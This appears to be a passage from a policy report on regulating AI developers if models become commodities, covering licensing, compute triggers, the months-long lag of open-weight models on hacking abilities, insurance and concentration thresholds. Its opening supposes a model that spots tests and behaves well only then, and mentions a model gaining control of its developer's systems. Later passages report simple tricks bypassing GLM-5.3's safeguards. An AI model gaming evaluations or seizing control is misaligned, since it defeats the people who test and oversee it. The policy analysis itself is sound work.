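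The regulator can reduce this problem by ordering a developer to withdraw only its newest model and keep an older one running. Customers that run essential services could also be required to keep a tested backup from another supplier. Neither measure would help much if the danger came from the company's whole computer system, for example because a model had gained control of it.

The hardest problem is deciding when a model is safe enough. Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that its ability to assess safety has a "significant limitation", because a model may recognize that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured failure rate would be 1%, so it would meet a 2% limit. More tests of the same kind would reduce the margin of error around the 1% estimate but would not bring it closer to 5%.

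A regulator may be able to tell that a model is worse than its predecessor before it can tell whether any model is safe. OpenAI made that kind of comparison when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves, so it may be more dangerous than its predecessor even if it fails at the same rate.

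## What should change if models become a commodity

Models become a commodity when many suppliers sell near-equivalent ones and the price falls toward the cost of running them. This would remove the main reason for utility regulation, because customers could leave a supplier that overcharged them. The models' hazards would remain, and a licensing authority would have much less control over them.

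### What stops working

Suppose competition has pushed the price of a million tokens down to the running cost of $1. A price cap of $1.20 would change nothing, and a cap of 80 cents would drive sellers out of the market. A duty to serve everyone would also matter little, since a customer refused by one company could buy much the same thing from another.

Safety work would be harder to pay for. A seller with $1 billion in revenue and a profit margin of 1% earns $10 million a year, so it could not absorb $50 million of safety work. If every seller had to do the same work, they could all raise their prices by 5% to cover it. But the law would have to reach every seller, and many of them are abroad. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. An American agency cannot send inspectors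 to their offices, and American customers can download the models for free.

Revoking a license would harm customers less, since they could move to other suppliers, but it would not affect copies of a model that the developer had already published. In its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute points out that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

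A market can have many sellers without having many different models. If 20 companies host the same open-weight model, customers can choose the cheapest host, but they will get a model with the same flaws from all 20.

### Three kinds of market

The right policy depends on which part of the industry has become a commodity.

| What is a commodity | Who still has market power | What regulation can still do |
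|---|---|---|
| Models of every quality, and also chips and cloud | Nobody for long | Set minimum standards for all sellers and users |
| Older models only, while a few companies sell the best ones | Frontier developers, for some months after each release | License the frontier and prepare for its abilities to spread |
| Models of every quality, but not chips or cloud | Chip and cloud companies | Apply utility rules to those companies and give them some safety duties |

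In late 2026 a few companies still sell the best models, and chips and cloud computing remain concentrated too, but cheaper models follow some months behind. Epoch AI put the average delay for open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. On test tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents on tasks where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

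Customers already use open models at large scale. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that two newer Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By August, Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API was processing at the end of March. The comparison somewhat favors the open models, because OpenAI's figure is several months older and leaves out ChatGPT.

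Cloutier and colleagues say that a fully commoditized model market would be disastrous for the leading developers' profit margins, which is also a reason to doubt that such a market would last. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month above running costs until followers match it. A seven-month lead would earn $1.4 billion, enough for the developer to build another model, but a four-month lead would earn only $800 million, and the developer would stop. Progress would then depend on governments, or on companies that profit from something else, such as selling computing power. A legislature that had repealed its frontier rules when models became a commodity might need them again.

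If models become a commodity but computing power does not, the profit moves to whoever owns the computers. If dozens of companies sold the same service for $10, spent $7 of that on cloud computing, and made no profit, a 20% increase in cloud prices would force them all to charge $11.40. Customers could not avoid the increase by changing models, so the utility rules that Narechania and Sitaraman propose for the cloud would be as useful as they are now.

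### Why open models leave chips and cloud concentrated

Narechania and Sitaraman anticipated the argument that open-weight models would solve the problem of monopoly, and gave four reasons to doubt it. One is that "open" covers a range of practices. A developer may publish a model's weights but not its training data, or attach a license that forbids using the model to compete with the developer. They also point out that an open model doesn't add suppliers of chips or cloud computing.

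An open model also has to run on somebody's computers, and the companies that own most of the computers sell models of their own. In 2019 Amazon's cloud business released a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product, and used it to compete with MongoDB. Narechania and Sitaraman expect cloud companies to favor their own models in similar ways until the open ones fall behind. They mention Firefox, a free web browser whose best ideas reappeared in browsers from Google, Apple and Microsoft, which then overtook it.

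Finally, a dominant company can use openness to stay dominant. Google gives away its Android operating system, which attracts app developers and helps Google compete with Apple, yet the two companies share nearly the whole market for phone software. Meta gained similarly from PyTorch, its free software for building AI models, because researchers who use it produce work that Meta can easily adopt.

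The points about chips and cloud have held up better than the rest. GLM-5.3 has an MIT license, which lets anyone use and sell the model with almost no conditions, so restrictive licenses are a weaker objection than they were in 2024. Fireworks's volume suggests that open models have gained more than a foothold, despite the cloud companies' advantages. Goldstein and Salib add that integration can create competition, since Google gave Nvidia a rival by designing its own AI chips. None of this reduces concentration in the cloud market itself.

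### Different rules for leading and lagging models

In a 2023 paper, Vipra and Korinek recommended strict regulation of the most capable models and a lighter approach to the rest. As of December 2026, Congress has not enacted their proposal.

They wanted antitrust agencies to keep the frontier market open to challengers. Agencies would review mergers and exclusive deals with cloud companies, and regularly collect information on developers' costs to help them recognize predatory pricing. They would also watch for developers favoring some companies over others. OpenAI had given a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which might have put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. Breaking up a developer would be a last resort.

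Vipra and Korinek thought that if frontier models became important enough to the economy, developers might need licenses with conditions on safety, price and quality of service. A developer might have to report outages, make it easier for customers to switch to another model, and invest in safety research in proportion to its risks, much as banks must hold capital in proportion to theirs. Vipra and Korinek were less confident about price caps, because a developer's costs change quickly and are hard for a regulator to find out.

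They expected strong competition behind the frontier, so they saw less for antitrust agencies to do there. The rules they wanted for all models govern how the models are used. For example, a ban on discrimination in lending would apply whether a bank's staff or a model decides on the loan. The same would go for professional licensing and liability rules. Regulators could apply these rules without knowing who built the model or how many competitors the developer has, so the rules would still work if models became a commodity.

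Vipra and Korinek did not claim that competition is always good or bad for safety. Rivalry can lead developers to release models early and skimp on research into their dangers. But a monopolist's profits can pay for larger models, which may bring new dangers sooner. Commoditization would probably leave developers with weak incentives for safety but also slow progress at the frontier. That could improve safety if the worst dangers come from future models, but not if existing models are already dangerous enough.

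### Four to seven months

AISI's July study measured how long a dangerous ability stays in the hands of a few companies. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could do to others that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on this test as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months.

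AISI treats the result on the simulated network as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It may also have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The two agencies then tested Kimi K3 together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they report that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. As of April, only one model had ever finished it.

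Open-weight models' lag behind the closed frontier may not be shrinking steadily. In an October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, considers it closer. Its paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The paper also reports a result that others can check, that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

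A license that applied only to frontier developers would therefore not keep a hacking ability from spreading for long. It would give everyone else between four and seven months to prepare, and its value depends on how they use that time. Suppose that every three months, half of the organizations that still have a security flaw fix it. Then 60% would have fixed it after four months and 80% after seven, so the three extra months would halve the number still exposed.

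The licensing procedure could waste some of this time. If the authority takes three months to review a closed model and foreign developers keep working at their usual speed, a comparable open model would arrive one to four months after the closed one is released, instead of four to seven. Security teams should therefore get access during the review. The loss would be smaller if foreign developers learn partly by studying the released closed model, because the review would then delay them too.

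A license would also improve protection against theft and against accidents inside the company. A thief who stole the newest model's weights would reduce the four to seven months to zero.

The next test of the delay is how soon an open model can match GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If open models keep to the same delay, one would match GPT-6 Astra between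 January and April 2027. But AISI warned in July that its estimate of the delay could not show whether open models would reproduce the most recent jumps in ability.

### How a compute trigger goes out of date

Compute triggers such as California's (10^26 operations) and the European Union's (10^25) go out of date because better training methods reduce the computation that any given ability requires. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the number of years until a tenth of the computation is enough is

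t = ln(10) / ln(g)

If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that needed 10^26 operations needs 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If it improves sixfold, this takes about 1.3 years. In both cases, the requirement falls below California's 10^26 trigger almost immediately and below Europe's 10^25 trigger at the end of the period.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 10^25 operations are enough | Operations needed after seven months |
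|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 3.5 × 10^25 |

These rates are very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls almost threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. The study covered models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text, so the computation needed for hacking or laboratory skills may fall at a different rate. Sixfold a year is just above the study's range, but it is a reasonable fast case because the estimate leaves out newer methods such as reinforcement learning and training on another model's answers.

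The last column of the table suggests that these triggers have more urgent problems than efficiency gains. Over seven months, those gains reduce the necessary computation by 29% to 65%. If the leader used 5 × 10^26 operations, then at any of these rates a follower seven months later would still need more than 10^26 to match it, unless it copied from the leader. A Chinese developer's model could be well above the trigger and still escape the law, because American officials have no power over the company. Removing the safeguards from a published model takes so little computation that no practical trigger would cover it.

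A regulator can adjust the trigger, but both ways of doing so have drawbacks. Cutting it to a third each year would keep it at roughly the same ability, but would bring in more and smaller developers every year. Raising it in step with the largest training runs would keep the number of developers small, but models with the same ability would fall further below it. If those runs grow fourfold a year, a trigger of 10^26 operations would rise to 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that once needed 10^26 operations would then need only about 1.1 × 10^25, or less than 1% of the trigger. A rising trigger makes sense for finding new dangers, but the law should refer to the ability itself when testers have already identified the danger.

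### Rules that do not need a few large developers

A government could set minimum standards for every model sold in its territory, like safety standards for electrical goods. Sellers would have to report serious incidents and show that each model had passed tests for a short list of dangerous abilities. Testing each model once would be cheaper than making every seller test it. If 100 companies sell the same ten models and a test costs $5 million, testing each model once would cost $50 million, while one test per company would cost $500 million. The FCC's Part 68 rules took the same approach to telephones.

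A standard for sellers has no effect on people who download a model and run it themselves, including those most likely to misuse it. A country could forbid its hosting companies to offer a dangerous model, but criminals would use a foreign host. International agreement would help, and it may be possible. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security companies tested it. The delay was voluntary and short, but it suggests that some Chinese developers accept part of the argument for caution.

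Chip and cloud companies are easier to regulate because there are few of them. Microsoft's 2023 plan would have required data centers to identify certain customers and report very large training runs. Cloud companies could also suspend a customer whose computers were attacking others. These controls work much better for training than for use. A frontier training run might cost $1 billion, whereas AISI's simulated attacks with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 each. To find a job that small, a cloud company would have to examine what nearly all its customers were doing, including its competitors' confidential work.

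Attackers can also run models without the cloud. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it takes up 320 gigabytes of memory. That is too much for a home computer but not for a single large server, which a criminal group could buy. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Duties on cloud companies would therefore delay individual attackers more than organized ones.

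Vipra and Korinek's rules for deployers, the businesses that use a model in their own products and decisions, avoid most of these difficulties. Hospitals, banks and schools are domestic, easy to find and already regulated. The main objection is that a deployer can't see inside the model it uses. A small clinic can't check whether a diagnostic model fails for some kinds of patient, so the rules would have to let it rely on a published test. Rules for honest businesses also don't stop criminals, and badly designed rules can discourage people from using their judgment. Vipra and Korinek describe American hospitals that penalize nurses for overriding an algorithm that turns out to be right, which leads some nurses to follow it even when they think it is wrong.

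Liability has a similar gap, because victims of an attack may never learn who ran the model, and the developer may be a foreign company with little money. The law could instead require hosts and deployers to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to charge more for badly tested models, and could compare claims across thousands of customers.

Insurance works poorly, however, when one flaw affects everyone. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million because their diagnostic model fails. If the hospitals use unrelated models, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and rarely much more than $160 million. If they all use one model that fails either everywhere or nowhere, the average is the same, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion. An insurer with only $200 million in reserve would go bankrupt, and most hospitals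 would get nothing. The state would have to cap insurers' losses and pay the rest itself, or limit how many hospitals could depend on one model.

### Preparing defenses before an ability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains why society usually gets a warning before a dangerous AI ability spreads. More efficient training lets more people reach an existing ability, but it also lets the companies with the most computers go further, so those companies will probably discover a dangerous ability first. If they tell the government what they have found, others can prepare before it spreads.

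Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview by giving the model to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The number alone does not show how much safer anyone became, because a vulnerability remains dangerous until the software's owner fixes it and users install the fix.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers. The makers of Firefox publish corrections to its code before users receive them, and in the meantime anyone can read a correction and work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six recent releases and build a working attack on each, for about $1,000 worth of computing. A user would only have had to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords. Software makers can deliver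 fixes sooner after publishing them, but users who delay their updates will still be exposed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, go further and argue that governments should prioritize resilience over preventing AI from spreading. They argue that restrictions require close control over who may build models, which concentrates power, and that a society that has relied on restrictions is badly prepared when they fail. They would put defenses where the harm occurs. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a salesman or a thief, but an email filter can check the sender's address and the links in the message.

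Their argument is strong for fraud and much hacking, where defenders can use the same models as attackers and can repair the damage, but it is weaker for biological weapons. A software company can fix a flaw in days, while a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even in an emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, which leaves time to adapt. But attackers may adopt a new model faster than hospitals and water companies can improve their security. Delaying the spread of an ability is worth more where defense is slow, even if the delay is only a few months.

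Defenses remain useful whatever happens to the market. A water company with good security is safer whether an attacker uses a monopolist's model or a free one. AI developers would not have to pay for these defenses unless the law required it. A small charge on chip sales or frontier revenue could fund them, although it would collect nothing from free models and would raise less as models became commodities.

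### A law for a market nobody can predict

A legislature that acts now cannot know which of the three markets it will have in five years. It could pass a law in which each duty applies only while the condition that justifies it holds. As of December 2026, no American law treats AI developers this way.

| Duties | When they apply | When they lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, minimum tests, rules for deployers | Always | Never |
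| Security, inspectors and rules for internal use | When a developer works at the frontier, by ability or by research spending | When it no longer does |
| Approval before release | When a model is clearly more dangerous than any open-weight model | When open-weight models have caught up |
| Equal access and, if that fails, price regulation | When a market has been highly concentrated for a set period | When it has been competitive for a set period |

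The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares in percent. Ten equal companies score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. A law might impose access duties after the index has stayed above 2,500 for two years, and lift them after it has stayed below 1,800 for two years. The gap between the thresholds would keep the duties from coming and going with every new model.

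The result depends heavily on where the agency draws the boundary of the market. Suppose customers spend $60 billion on frontier models, with 70% going to one company and 30% to another, and $40 billion on cheaper models from 20 companies of equal size. The frontier alone scores 5,800, far above the switch, but all models together score 2,168, which is below it. An antitrust agency would ask whether enough customers would leave if the frontier companies raised their prices by 5% or 10%. Many probably would for routine work, but few could for long and difficult tasks. The agency should count tokens as well as revenue, since a free model that millions of people use has no sales. It would need separate scores for chips and cloud.

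Companies could try to stay just under a threshold, and two years is a long time for a start-up that a dominant supplier has shut out. The waiting period could be shorter for equal-access rules than for price regulation, because a mistaken access rule does less harm and is easier to reverse. The agency may also be slow to stop regulating companies, so the duties should lapse automatically by law unless the agency shows that the market is still concentrated.

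The telephone industry offers a precedent for removing price rules as a market becomes competitive. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% in 1994. In 1995 the FCC stopped classifying AT&T as a dominant long-distance company and lifted most of the price rules that had never applied to its smaller competitors. The safety specifications for telephones stayed in force because competition did not make a faulty telephone less dangerous.

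The FCC could make that decision because it had ten years of figures on AT&T's sales. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. Developers publish their prices, but rarely their running costs or the number of tokens they sell. Collecting cost information regularly, as Vipra and Korinek propose, would be an inexpensive first step, but the agency would need several years of it to distinguish a lasting monopoly from a single good year.
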